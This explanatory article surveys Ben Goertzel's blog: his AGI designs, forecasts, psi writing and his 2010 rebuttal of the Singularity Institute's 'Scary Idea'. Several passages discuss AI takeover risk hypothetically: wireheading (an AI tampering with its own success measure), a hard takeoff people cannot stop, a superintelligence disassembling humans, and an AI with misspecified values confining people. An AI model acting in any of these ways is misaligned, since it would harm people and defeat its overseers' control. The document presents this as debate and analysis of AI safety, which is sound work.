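# The Multiverse According to Ben: Ben Goertzel's blog on artificial general intelligence and the Singularity

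## What is The Multiverse According to Ben, and what did Goertzel write about there?

*The Multiverse According to Ben* is the personal blog of Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who has spent most of his career trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle the broad range of problems that humans can. Since at least 2005 he has written there about AI designs, philosophy and futurism, and complained about academic publishing. In its best-known post, published on 29 October 2010, he rejected what he called the "Scary Idea", the claim that advanced AGI built without a design for provable safety is highly likely to end the human race.

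Goertzel was born in Rio de Janeiro in 1966 to American parents and earned a doctorate in mathematics at Temple University in 1989. He taught for eight years at universities in the United States, Australia and New Zealand, then co-founded a software company that, as he put it in *Transhumanisten Interview* (2011), "crashed and burned". From 2001 he ran two small AI firms, Novamente and Biomind, funded by consulting income. He later led the software team behind the humanoid robot Sophia, and he now heads SingularityNET, a platform on which AI programs from different makers can cooperate. In his May 2021 CV, Goertzel (2021) counted 16 books of his own and about 150 refereed papers.

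Much of the blog takes for granted a few ideas from Goertzel's futurist circles. The Singularity is a predicted period in which AI beyond human level makes technology and society change faster than people can follow. The usual argument is that designing AI takes intelligence, so an AI better at it than its makers could design a better successor, which could design a better one still. People who accept this argument disagree about how fast AI would improve. In a hard takeoff, this self-improvement would take AI from roughly human level to vastly superhuman very quickly, perhaps too fast for anyone to step in. In a slow takeoff, researchers would have time to study the early systems and correct them.

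Friendly AI is a term from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, for AI designed so that its goals reliably stay good for humans. This is hard to make reliable because a program that can rewrite its own code could also rewrite its goals.

### The blog and its readers

The archive runs from at least 29 April 2005, when Goertzel posted his attempts to hold a conversation with the prize-winning chatbot ALICE, to at least 31 July 2020, when he assessed OpenAI's new language model in *GPT3 -- Super-Cool but Not a Path to AGI* (2020). By December 2005, in *A General Theory of the Development of Forms* (2005), he was planning a single theory of how patterns grow in children's minds, in embryos and in the early universe. His subjects could change from week to week. Between late October and the end of December 2010, he attacked the Scary Idea, defended a study of precognition and, in *Will Decreasing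 Scarcity Allow us to Approach an Optimal (Meta-)Society?* (2010), revived a plan for society he had drawn up at 19.

On his website's *Research* page, Goertzel explains that most of his research of recent decades never reached print, and that some fairly technical ideas "ended up as" posts on the blog because sketching a post is quicker than writing a paper. In *New goertzel.org site!*, written when he was 44, he called the blog the place for his "half-baked ideas". Readers therefore get the ideas early, usually without proofs or peer review.

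One technical problem Goertzel returned to on the blog was how an AI could keep its original goals while rewriting itself. In August 2008, Goertzel (2008) introduced a paper on the question and warned that its equations proved nothing. In June 2020, Goertzel (2020) sketched another approach that, if it held up, would make it feasible for an AI already far along in self-improvement to approximately preserve its goals.

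*Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010) came between the two. Its title comes from a Chinese friend's remark that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional parent to nag it about its goals. In Goertzel's design, that parent is a "Goal Evaluator" outside the AI that scores every possible future by how well it meets the goal. Inside the AI, one program predicts where each candidate version of the AI's operating code would lead, and another searches for better candidates. A fixed top-level program then installs the version with the highest expected score. A hard-wired tester checks how well the predictor would have done on past data. The goal also includes keeping this whole arrangement in place.

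Goertzel conjectured that such a system would provably preserve its architecture if the evaluator works correctly and nobody tampers with the hardware. Other work interrupted him partway through a proof, so he posted the sketch instead. The design leaves open how to build an evaluator that updates the goals as the world changes while keeping to their spirit, which he thought was the hard part.

One reader, Bob Mottram, objected that any system with inflexible goals dies out in the long run. Goertzel largely agreed, but answered that a design for the medium term was still worth having. Another reader, Tim Tyler, wanted proof first that the system would not "wirehead" itself, or tamper with its own measure of success instead of doing its job. Goertzel replied that it could do so only by altering the architecture or the evaluator, so proving that the architecture stays fixed would be enough.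 This holds only if the AI cannot reach the evaluator, which is close to what Tyler was asking him to show.

By the autumn of 2010, people influenced by the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, were leaving hostile comments on a post about Goertzel's own AI project, and others were emailing him to ask for a full reply. He wrote the Scary Idea post in response. Outside the blog, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism, reprinted some of his philosophical writing. The March 2011 interview was for a Danish transhumanist site, and the English text appeared on the blog.

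Since October 2022, a good part of this writing has moved to Goertzel's Substack newsletter, *Eurykosmotron*. He now comments on new AI systems there, from *Is ChatGPT Real Progress Toward Human-Level AGI?* (2023) to two October 2024 posts on OpenAI's o1 model. He also continues his argument with Yudkowsky there, most recently in October 2025, and publishes his more speculative work. In *Paraconsistent Interzones*, he uses logics that tolerate some contradictions to explain the fringes of human attention, and applies them to the memory of his current AGI design.

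### His position at the Singularity Institute

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) was a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 to speed up the development of AI. It later turned to studying the risks of AI, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Goertzel had admired Yudkowsky's work for years. His praise for Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* appears at the front of it, where he calls it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". He signed the praise as chief technology officer of Webmind, which later failed.

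In 2008 the institute and Novamente jointly provided the first funding for OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source AGI project, and he became the institute's Director of Research. The entry *Ben Goertzel* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, records the title and the year. Goertzel wrote in the Scary Idea post that OpenCog was the only research he ever directed there, and that other people always ran the rest. Occasional talk of working in a more unified way came to nothing. The institute's link to OpenCog weakened when Tyler Emerson handed the leadership to Michael Vassar. After the institute decided that OpenCog was no longer within its focus, Goertzel waited a while and then gave up the title. In October 2010 he was still an adviser to the institute, and he and Vassar both sat on the board of Humanity+, a transhumanist organisation that Goertzel chaired.

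When Goertzel later quarreled with the institute, he knew its people and had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, but he had never run the safety research whose conclusions he disputed. He was also building the kind of system the institute thought dangerous, which gave him practical knowledge of AGI design and an obvious stake in the dispute.

In a 2008 post on empathy, Goertzel gave his own view of what would make AI safe. He wrote that people understand each other's feelings in two ways, by inferring them from cues and by simulating them with their own emotional machinery. He complained that AI researchers had made a start on the first and almost ignored the second. He suggested that an AI with both might go on valuing human existence and happiness after it had far outgrown human intelligence. The idea is appealing but incomplete, because a system can model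 someone's pain very well without caring about it, and the post describes no mechanism that would turn the simulation into concern.

### Cosmism and the meta-society

Most of the philosophy belongs to what Goertzel calls Cosmism, which combines transhumanism (the wish to overcome human limits through technology) with spiritual growth. He developed it on a sister blog, the Cosmist Manifesto, whose text the transhumanist Giulio Prisco (2010) dates to the summer of 2009. Goertzel then published it with Humanity+ Press as the book *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010). In *Cosmism as Old-Style Philosophy* (2009), he described it as a practical philosophy for his own life and predicted that existing religions would be of little use once people could upload their minds or talk to human-level AI. *Some Cosmist Principles* (2010) begins with panpsychism, the view that everything that exists has some form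 of awareness, and then suggests that the universe as a whole may be aware too.

The ethics rests on three values: joy, growth and choice. Goertzel tried to explain why these three in a March 2011 post on the main blog. He described growth as turning a present possibility into a future actuality, as when the form latent in a seed becomes a plant, and choice as turning a future possibility into a present actuality, by selecting a few of the many ways the plant might develop. In his account, growth alone would produce an undifferentiated sprawl, which choice prunes into interesting structures. He said only that joy "just is". The scheme is a neat description of change, but he gives no argument from it to the claim that growth is good, and some growth, such as that of tumours, is harmful.

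Goertzel's view of religion softened over these years. In November 2005 Bob McCue, a reader who had left the Mormon church, asked him about the grounds for religious belief. Goertzel answered that such beliefs may make individuals happier but harm the species, because they detract from the accurate observation that science depends on. On 20 November 2010 he spoke at an online workshop on transhumanist spirituality organised by Prisco, and he posted his notes the next day. He said that people's minds tie themselves in "knots" of fear and self-contradiction because the self dreads finding out that it is only a construct. He now saw both religion and science as ways past these knots, since religion opens people to experience beyond the self and science can make them give up cherished ideas that do not fit the evidence. He proposed trying to combine the two in the study of consciousness.

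The plan for society came out a month later. Goertzel had handwritten a design for a "meta-society" as a 19-year-old graduate student in New York, under the influence of Marxism and anarchism. In this design, the population is divided into many small groups, each with a plot of land and the freedom to live as it likes. New groups queue for land, and a computer algorithm allocates it to prevent favouritism. A weak central government, funded by light taxes, polices the environment and enforces a few rules, which forbid city-states to invade or rob one another or to imprison people. Orphans and outcasts can go to city-states that the government runs.

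In 2010 he added an argument that this design is close to optimal if resources are plentiful. He based the argument on work by Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist who had defined an idealised agent called AIXI. In Goertzel's paraphrase, the agent searches all possible programs at every step, keeps those that give the best odds of reaching its goal, and acts on the shortest of them. Hutter proved that a formal version of this agent is, in a precise sense, maximally intelligent, given unlimited computing power. Goertzel reasoned in the same way about societies. If some social order X were better than the meta-society, he argued, people would notice and set up their city-states to produce X. Therefore no order can be much better than the meta-society, because the meta-society can always turn into it.

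He admitted that the argument had loopholes, and one appears in his own text. At 19 he had worried about city-states that brainwash their members, and had found no remedy except the right to leave. But the proof depends on people recognising that X is better, and the members of such a state may never hear of X. Some social orders also work only if nearly everyone joins, and a federation based on the freedom to opt out would struggle to produce them. The analogy with Hutter is loose as well, since AIXI is optimal for a given goal, while the citizens of a meta-society disagree about the goal. Goertzel himself noted that a superhuman AI, if there were one, would have to choose to respect the arrangement. He thought that a benevolent one might even serve as the central government.

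### Consciousness and psi

On 22 October 2005 Goertzel posted a theory of consciousness drawn from quantum physics. A quantum system can be in a combination of several states at once, and the parts interfere like overlapping waves. In the older account, a measurement collapses the combination into a single state, and the physicist Eugene Wigner suggested in the 1960s that consciousness causes the collapse. Physicists who work with decoherence don't need a collapse, because contact with surrounding particles suppresses the interference until the parts behave like separate, ordinary alternatives.

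Goertzel wanted an equivalent of Wigner's idea that would fit this newer picture, and he proposed that consciousness is the process of decoherence. He treated consciousness as the process of observing, and said that an observation physically happens when something registers in a memory from which it can later be retrieved. When a system decoheres, it leaves traces in the particles around it, and one could in principle reconstruct the event from those traces. He therefore counted every decoherence event as an observation. Most of these observations are spread over a wide region, but some are concentrated in one place, such as a brain that keeps a fairly accurate record of a picture it has seen.

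The conclusion follows almost entirely from Goertzel's definitions. If "memory" covers any trace that could in principle be read, then a warm stone is observing all the time. Earlier in the same post, he wrote that calling everything conscious solves nothing, because one must then explain why some things are more conscious than others. His point about concentrated records begins to explain that difference, though a hard disk also keeps concentrated records. He did not claim to have explained why any of this should feel like something, and left that question to a forthcoming book.

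That same day he wrote about psi, a term for claimed abilities, such as precognition and telepathy, that known physics does not explain. He cited experiments, some of them at Princeton University, in which people tried to influence random physical events by concentrating. They succeeded about 51% of the time over tens of thousands of trials, compared with the 50% expected by chance. He reasoned that if the effect was real, one could couple it to a quantum apparatus and send signals into the past. He left open whether it was real, but did not address the possibility that a small fault in the equipment or record-keeping would look just as significant over that many trials.

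Five years later he wrote about a dispute over psi that involved experimental data. Daryl Bem, a psychologist at Cornell University, had run nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, published as *Feeling the Future* (2011). He took standard psychological tests and reversed the order of events. In the first experiment, 100 students saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the picture's position at random only after the guess. The students were right 53.1% of the time for erotic pictures and 49.8% for the other pictures, compared with 50% expected by chance. In two later experiments, people took a memory test and then practised a random selection of the words. They seemed to have remembered more of the words they would later practise. Bem reported statistically significant results in eight of the nine experiments.

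Goertzel praised the work in *H+ Magazine*. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues then criticised it in *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data* (2011), which was circulating as a draft by November 2010. On 23 November Goertzel answered three of their points, which he took from someone else's summary.

The first complaint was that Bem had formed some of his hypotheses after looking at the data. A researcher who tests five kinds of picture, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 23% chance of at least one false alarm, and the result looks far more impressive if he reports only the kind that worked. Goertzel replied that scientists ordinarily work this way and that Bem was just being honest about it. He treated the complaint as a version of the "file drawer" problem, in which failed studies go unpublished, and argued that it would take a huge number of hidden failures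 to cancel out the whole psi literature. But counting unpublished studies doesn't correct for flexible analysis in the published ones. Goertzel also gave an after-the-fact explanation of his own, arguing that a special effect for erotic pictures was unsurprising given the role of sex in evolution, whereas one for pictures of cheese would have been strange.

Next came the charge that Bem had confused two probabilities, that of the data given the hypothesis and that of the hypothesis given the data. The rule connecting them is

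posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds,

where the Bayes factor measures how much likelier the data are if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose that the data are 20 times likelier under precognition. Someone who began with odds of one to a million should end at about one to 50,000, while someone who began with even odds should end at 20 to one. Goertzel called this criticism "pretty silly". One could just as well start from a high prior, he said, on the strength of earlier studies and anecdotes. He was right that Bem's data cannot dictate where a reader starts. But if the starting point matters that much, a significant result cannot by itself establish precognition, and that was what the critics were saying.

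Goertzel took the third point most seriously. Wagenmakers and colleagues had reanalysed the data with a Bayesian t-test, which produces a Bayes factor that does not depend on anyone's prior odds for psi. Of ten tests, one gave substantial evidence for precognition, three gave substantial evidence against it, and six were too weak to count either way. For the erotic pictures, the data were only about 1.6 times more likely under precognition than under chance. Goertzel summarised the results as positive but in need of a larger sample, which omits the three tests that gave evidence against precognition. He said he had not examined whether the new test was appropriate and hoped to hear from a statistician friendly to psi, such as Jessica Utts. Utts joined Bem in a 2011 reply, which argued that the critics had assumed unrealistically large effects.

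He also made two predictions that others could check. He was "quite sure" that the same test, applied to all psi experiments, would give a highly significant result. A related forecast came true in 2015, when Bem and three co-authors pooled 90 experiments of Bem's type and reported a Bayes factor in the billions. His second prediction was that if people repeated Bem's experiments and kept getting similar results, the sample would eventually be large enough to satisfy the critics.

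In *Failing the Future*, Stuart Ritchie, Richard Wiseman and Christopher French (2012) repeated one of the memory experiments in three preregistered studies, with 50 participants in each, and found no effect. Preregistering a study means publicly committing to its method and analysis before collecting data, which removes the freedom that the first criticism was about. In *Correcting the Past*, Jeff Galak and colleagues (2012) tested 3,289 people in seven experiments on the memory effect and found an average effect indistinguishable from zero.

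The largest preregistered test was the Transparent Psi Project, which Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues published in 2023. Believers and sceptics designed it together as a repeat of the curtain experiment with erotic pictures. Its 2,115 participants made 37,836 guesses and were right 49.89% of the time. Luck typically moves the hit rate in a sample of that size by about a quarter of a percentage point, so the result is consistent with chance. Bem's 53.1% is about twelve times that amount above 50%.

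This was the larger sample that Goertzel had said would settle the matter, and it did not show the effect. That also counts against the pooled result of 2015, because any flexibility in the component studies carries over into a meta-analysis. In 2010 Goertzel had defended Bem by saying, correctly, that his methods were normal for psychology. Many psychologists later came to see that as a reason to change the methods. The biography on Goertzel's website, which he wrote after moving to the Seattle area in 2020, still lists parapsychology among his fields of research.

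## How did Goertzel plan to build AGI, and how have his forecasts held up?

Throughout the blog's main years, Goertzel was trying to build one AI design, CogPrime, which he says he has been refining since about 1996. From 2008, his teams built it in the OpenCog software. He believed AI researchers had already invented most of the methods a mind needs, and the hard part was getting them to work together.

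### How the design works

CogPrime is built around a shared memory called the AtomSpace, a network of nodes and links. A node stands for an object, a word or an idea, and a link records how things relate. Links can join more than two nodes, as well as other links, so the system can store a claim about a claim, such as "Anna thinks the tower is stable". Nodes and links also have numbers for how likely they are to be true, how much evidence supports them and how much they matter at the moment.

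A logic engine uses these numbers to reason from uncertain knowledge. Suppose a robot knows how often wide towers (A) are stable (B), and how often stable towers please its teacher (C). It can then estimate how often wide towers will please her:

P(C|A) = P(B|A) × P(C|B) + P(not B|A) × P(C|not B)

If 90% of wide towers are stable, and the teacher likes 80% of stable towers and 20% of unstable ones, the estimated share of wide towers the teacher likes is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. This assumes the teacher cares about width only because it makes a tower stable. The engine also tracks how much evidence it has, so a conclusion drawn from three towers counts for less than one drawn from 300.

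Skills such as stacking a block come from a component that writes small programs. It generates many candidates, scores how well each does the job, and varies the best to make new ones. Another component manages attention like a small economy. Items in the AtomSpace gain importance when they help to reach a goal, pass some of it to their neighbours, and lose it when they go unused. The other components work mostly on the important items, and the system eventually deletes the least important.

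Goertzel expected intelligence to come from combining methods, which he called "cognitive synergy". The New Atlantis (2009) reported that at the 2009 Singularity Summit he listed several kinds of memory, including memory for facts, events and skills, and wanted them all in one knowledge base. The reason for combining methods is that each one soon faces too many possibilities when used alone. If every step of an argument can use any of 100 stored statements, there are 100^10 possible ten-step arguments, or 1 followed by 20 zeros. If the attention component narrows the choice to five statements per step, about ten million remain, which a computer can search.

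But the narrowing helps only if the right statement is among the five. Knowing what is relevant is a large part of intelligence, so the design depends on its attention component doing one of the hardest parts of the problem well. In *CogPrime*, Goertzel (2012) offered what he called a qualitative argument that a completed system would reach human-level intelligence after a modest amount of experience in a reasonably rich world. He and seven co-authors also published a peer-reviewed version, *The cogprime architecture for embodied Artificial General Intelligence*. The argument gives reasons to try the design, but only a working system could confirm its conclusion.

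### One instruction, followed through the system

On 10 October 2010, Goertzel announced that he had finished a 900-page book on the CogPrime design. Its last chapter describes how CogPrime would respond to the instruction "Build me something surprising out of blocks." The example is a hypothetical robot that has so far built only towers and walls for its teacher.

The language component turns the sentence into nodes and links representing the teacher, the blocks and the idea of something surprising. The robot has a standing goal of pleasing its teacher, and the logic engine infers that doing what she asks will probably please her. Importance then spreads from the request to related memories, including those of what she has already watched it build. The logic engine infers from these memories that another tower will not surprise her.

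The robot now needs a new idea, which CogPrime can form by blending old concepts. It might combine "dog" and "bridge" into a dog whose body is an arch. The program-writing component searches for a sequence of movements that would build this shape and tests the candidates in an internal simulation, where most of the structures collapse. The logic engine shortens the search by ruling out designs with the heavy blocks on top. The robot builds the best candidate, watches the teacher's reaction and updates its numbers.

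This is a thought experiment about a finished system. It explains least about the steps that need the most intelligence, such as picking a good blend or guessing what will surprise someone. Goertzel acknowledged that the design still contained several research problems, each big enough for a doctoral thesis, but thought them solvable. He expected the book to come out in 2011, but the volume that sets out the architecture, *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 2*, appeared in 2014.

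### From Webmind to Hyperon

Goertzel first tried to build AGI on a large scale at Webmind, where he had a 45-person AGI research team between 1998 and 2001. According to *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023), Goertzel wanted Webmind to run as a swarm of pattern-recognising agents spread across the internet, but the technology of the time could not support this. His next company, Novamente, built a more structured system, and part of its code became OpenCog in 2008.

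By October 2010 he estimated that about 40% of CogPrime existed as working code. He warned that 40% of a brain does not have 40% of a brain's abilities, especially since Novamente had mostly built the parts that its commercial projects needed. The warning is reasonable if intelligence comes from synergy between the parts. But it also meant that poor results from a partial system would be only weak evidence against the design, and potential funders had little else by which to judge the design.

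In the same post he described OpenCog as software capable of supporting the whole project. His team later replaced it with Hyperon, a complete redesign that keeps the AtomSpace, partly because OpenCog did not scale well enough. Hyperon has its own programming language, MeTTa, intended for programs that inspect and rewrite themselves.

When Shapira interviewed him for *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* in the first half of 2026, Goertzel said that three years of work had produced a large-scale infrastructure that "basically works". His team was starting to move its older prototypes onto it. The main result he described was OmegaClaw, a prototype assistant that combines an ordinary large language model with a memory in the AtomSpace. It records what it did in earlier sessions and why, and it can rewrite its own code mid-conversation. Sometimes it broke itself this way, so the team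 had it test changes on a copy first.

Goertzel said OmegaClaw was the first practical system in his AGI career to show far more ability than he thought he was putting in. He gave no benchmark results and said the improvement would not necessarily show up on benchmarks yet. He also acknowledged that OmegaClaw was "piggybacking" on language models. A better memory may well make a language model more useful, but that is a much smaller claim than the one he made for CogPrime.

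### The $25 million plan

The post of 10 October 2010, which drew the hostile comments from the Singularity Institute's supporters, was mostly a budget. Goertzel wanted to build an "AGI toddler", a robot or virtual character with the general intelligence of a small child, which researchers could then teach and study. He asked for ten AI programmers, five engineers to make OpenCog run efficiently on many machines, five roboticists, five people to build a virtual world and five support staff. Goertzel, his long-time colleague Cassio Pennachin and a business manager brought the team to 33.

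The staff would cost about $4.3 million a year, at an average of $130,000 each including overheads. Hardware and an office would bring this to $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years. Goertzel thought the work might take as little as three years or as long as eight. In a cheaper country, the project would cost $13 million, or $10 million with more local staff.

The US version leaves only about $700,000 a year for computers and office space. Goertzel thought existing computers were powerful enough and that he needed more people. The companies that later led the field spent far more on computing. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said training the language model GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, four times Goertzel's entire budget.

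Goertzel argued that each part of CogPrime would very likely work roughly as expected, and that if they all did, the whole system should reach human-level AGI. But the parts could each be likely to work and still be unlikely to all work. If ten parts each have a 90% chance of working, and the chances are independent, there is only about a 35% chance that all ten will work. Even if they did, reaching human-level AGI would depend on synergy between them, which nobody had yet demonstrated.

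Several people who could afford the plan told him they would pay for it if they were confident it would succeed. He concluded that he needed an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration as startling as the first satellite, but he also needed money to build it.

In December 2017 SingularityNET raised about $36 million by selling a digital token. This was more than the US budget and nearly three times the overseas one, and Goertzel was by then living in Hong Kong, with developers in Ethiopia and Brazil. No AGI toddler appeared in the next five years. The comparison with those budgets is rough, because SingularityNET had promised its buyers a marketplace for AI services, and not all the money was available for CogPrime. In 2026 Shapira put the market value of the token's successor at $541 million. That is the combined value of all holders' tokens and is a poor guide to the research budget. Goertzel said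 the project pays developers from a reserve of tokens.

### The forecasts

In December 2005 Goertzel wrote that a small, brilliant team with a good design could build AGI with "3-8 years effort". He had just failed to persuade some investors, and he thought this was partly because the design was too complicated for them to grasp. In early 2024 he gave the same range in an interview with Koetsier, *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, but did not mention funding. He defined AGI there as a machine with the general intelligence of a very smart person on their best day. In Electronic Specifier's *Nine predictions for AI in 2026, from the father of AGI* (2026), he called AGI's arrival during 2026 "possible, not probable".

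| Date | Forecast | Condition | Due | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | AGI in 3 to 8 years | A small, dedicated team with a good design | 2008–2013, if work had started at once | Goertzel |
| 2006 | A positive Singularity in ten years | "If we really tried" | 2016 | The New Atlantis |
| 2009 | Seven years left | The same | 2016 | The New Atlantis |
| October 2010 | AGI toddler in about five years, perhaps 3 to 8 | $25 million and 33 people in the US | About 2015, if funding had come at once | Goertzel |
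| Early 2024 | AGI in 3 to 8 years | None stated | 2027–2032 | Koetsier |
| For 2026 | AGI "possible, not probable" that year | None stated | End of 2026 | Electronic Specifier |
| First half of 2026 | AGI in about 2029, perhaps 2027 to 2032 | None stated | 2027–2032 | Shapira |

The Singularity did not come in 2016. When Shapira suggested that Goertzel had been a decade early, Goertzel answered that he had promised AGI in ten years only "if we really, really try", and that companies and governments began trying seriously only after ChatGPT. This is a fair reading of his talk, and the progress since ChatGPT suggests that effort did matter. But the companies spent their money on a different kind of system, so their success does not show that CogPrime would have worked with $25 million.

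The condition also fits badly with his 2009 talk, in which he subtracted three years from the ten, as though he had predicted a date. If he meant ten years of serious effort, and nobody had yet made that effort, all ten years should still have remained.

A forecast that depends on funding is hard to refute while the funding is missing, but its assumptions can still be checked. In 2010 Goertzel assumed that OpenCog was an adequate base, but his team later rebuilt it. He allowed three to eight years for the whole toddler-level system, and the Hyperon infrastructure alone took three. Both suggest that he underestimated the work, regardless of funding. His more recent forecasts don't depend on funding, so they can be judged by whether they come true. He now agrees with the date of 2029 that the futurist Ray Kurzweil proposed in 2005, though in 2010 he complained that a date that late gave investors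 no reason to act before about 2025.

### Google and language models

After giving a talk at Google in May 2007, Goertzel explained in *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?* why he doubted that it was. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, had introduced him with a joke about entering "Human-level intelligence" in the company's planning software for the year 2030. Goertzel suspected that choosing a date 23 years away was a way to leave AGI for someone else to work on. The date in Norvig's joke now looks more accurate than Goertzel's own date of 2016, and is one year from Goertzel's current estimate.

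Goertzel was probably right about Google's plans in 2007. He also argued that AGI is a conceptual problem that a company focused on "great coding + lots of data" could not solve, and predicted that if Google ever had an AGI, it would have bought it rather than built it. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a company founded to build AGI, and one of DeepMind's founders had worked for Goertzel at Webmind. But in 2017 Google's own researchers invented the transformer, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, and the transformer's success came largely from data and scale.

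In January 2023 Goertzel made a similar judgement about ChatGPT, writing that the basic architecture of such systems was "totally incapable" of human-level general intelligence. He thought they recombined pieces of human knowledge without any underlying model of the world. One of his examples was a puzzle from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell: if abc becomes abd, what does xyz become? A person might answer xya, wrapping around to the start of the alphabet, or xyd. GPT-3 had answered xye, which Goertzel took as a sign that it could not think. A reader, Aurelia Song, objected that language models do not process text letter by letter, so such puzzles are an unfair test. She posted a conversation in which ChatGPT, after several wrong answers and some prompting, chose A as the letter to follow Z.

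Goertzel also predicted that enthusiasm for language models would look "quaint and ridiculous" by the mid to late 2020s. He had softened by 2024, when he told Koetsier that transformers might make up 20% of an eventual AGI and admitted that he had not foreseen how much of the economy they could affect without being AGI. He still expected AI to need logic systems for the long chains of reasoning behind an original scientific paper, and evolutionary program search for real creativity.

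The systems of late 2026 are strong evidence against the 2023 view. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its executives said it could mark the arrival of AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). A week later, the AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, compared the model with tests researchers have proposed for AGI in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). On one of these, ARC-AGI-3, a system must explore unfamiliar environments without instructions, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when the software kept its reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. Also in September, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous problem in mathematics. OpenAI said that a stronger internal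 model had generated the proof and that Astra had formalised and verified it.

Goertzel warned in 2023 that a language model might pass tests designed for people without being generally intelligent. This is a good reason to distrust exam results, but ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system handles unfamiliar situations, and a correct proof of a problem like Navier–Stokes would be hard to describe as a rearrangement of old knowledge. The AGI Society pointed out that there is no generally accepted test for AGI, and ARC-AGI-3's makers say that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is an AGI. People can therefore reasonably doubt that Astra is one, but it is much harder to maintain Goertzel's 2023 view that language models were "barking up the wrong tree".

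### His position in 2026

Goertzel now calls the language model an "amazing knowledge oracle" that should serve a different kind of mind. In his interview with Shapira, he pointed out that the leading systems are no longer pure language models. Companies combine the language models with memory stores, program interpreters and proof checkers, which supply some of the grounding he had said was missing. This partly supports his old view that intelligence requires several methods working together. But commercial systems put the language model at the centre and use the other methods to assist it, whereas Goertzel wants the language model in the supporting role. He still thinks his own group can reach AGI first.

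His strongest remaining argument is that an AGI would probably need to keep learning while it acts, as people do. Developers train a language model and then freeze its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. If they kept training it on each new experience, the new material would tend to overwrite the old, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A released model can take notes and reread them, but its weights stay the same until the developers update it. Goertzel hopes to train networks by predictive coding, in which each part of a network adjusts itself to predict the activity of its neighbours and could in principle keep doing so while the network is in use.

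Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its earlier reasoning, so it depended heavily on memory outside its weights, much as Goertzel would expect. But with that memory it almost completely solved the benchmark, which tests learning in unfamiliar surroundings. Notes may be a poorer substitute for learning over months in a job, where a person turns repeated experience into skill. Predictive coding might handle that better, but Goertzel himself says nobody has yet scaled it up.

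## Why did Goertzel reject the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea"?

The people who left hostile comments on Goertzel's OpenCog plan hoped it would fail. They thought building an AGI without a proof of Friendliness was much the same as killing everyone. One wrote that anyone who went ahead without being "100% sure that it's safe" was "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel doubted that this person worked with the institute, but many others made similar arguments to him, in public and by email.

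In his reply of 29 October, Goertzel praised the institute's conferences and attacked only one of its ideas. He agreed that AGI was an "existential risk", meaning that in the worst case it could wipe out humanity, and he thought the same of nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrow AI. But he rejected the stronger claim that AGI was highly likely to wipe out humanity unless it was designed to be provably safe.

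Most of the immediate replies came from LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded, where a member called radical_negative_one posted extracts. The economist Robin Hanson answered on his blog. Yudkowsky and Michael Anissimov, the institute's media director, do not appear to have published a full reply in 2010 or 2011.

### The four premises

Goertzel said he had never seen a clear logical argument for the Scary Idea, so he put one together from what he had read and heard. It has four premises:

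1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could quickly lose all respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff from an AGI that is not provably Friendly will very probably produce a system that does not respect people's right to exist.

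Goertzel was not quoting anyone in particular, but one LessWrong reader found that his version of the argument matched what the site had been publishing. Other readers looked for a single document setting out the argument. The nearest candidate was a 44-page paper by Yudkowsky, but a reader who checked it found little like the argument Goertzel had asked for. On 1 November another LessWrong post, *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, asked the institute to estimate how likely AI was to develop gradually rather than explosively. Goertzel's complaint was fair, even though he had understood the argument well.

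Goertzel found the premise about random minds "reasonably plausible". He wrote that enough intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings, but he was no surer of this than of the opposite. One LessWrong reader went further, arguing that a very intelligent AI would need empathy because cooperation is beneficial in the long run. Others answered with the economics of trade, in which both sides can benefit even if one is better at everything, because the stronger side still gains by concentrating on what it does best. But a superintelligence, unlike a human trader, could take the weaker partner apart and build something more useful from the atoms. This is a good reason not to rely on an AI's self-interest to keep people alive.

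Still, engineers aim for a particular kind of mind rather than picking one at random. What matters is how close they have to get, and that depends on how fragile human values are. Goertzel rejected the premise that they are fragile. He argued that human values must be fairly robust because they have changed over the centuries and already take many forms.

A reader in radical_negative_one's thread objected that this misunderstands the word "fragile". The main worry was that human values are hard to specify, and that a programmer who gets them nearly right may still get a terrible result. If an AI aims to keep people safe and healthy, but its designers forgot to include freedom, it might lock everyone indoors on the first day, without any drift in its values. The long history of changing human values does not answer this worry, because the people in that history already had the full set of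 values. Goertzel wrote later in the post that human value is "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting", which supports the objection.

Another reader accepted that human values are robust over generations, but pointed out that an AGI might act within weeks. He compared human values to a mountain, which can withstand the weather but not a fall into the sun. One reader supported Goertzel, noting that a short formula generates the intricate Mandelbrot set, so the apparent complexity of ethics does not prove that its core is complex. That is true, but an engineer would need the formula for ethics, and nobody had produced one.

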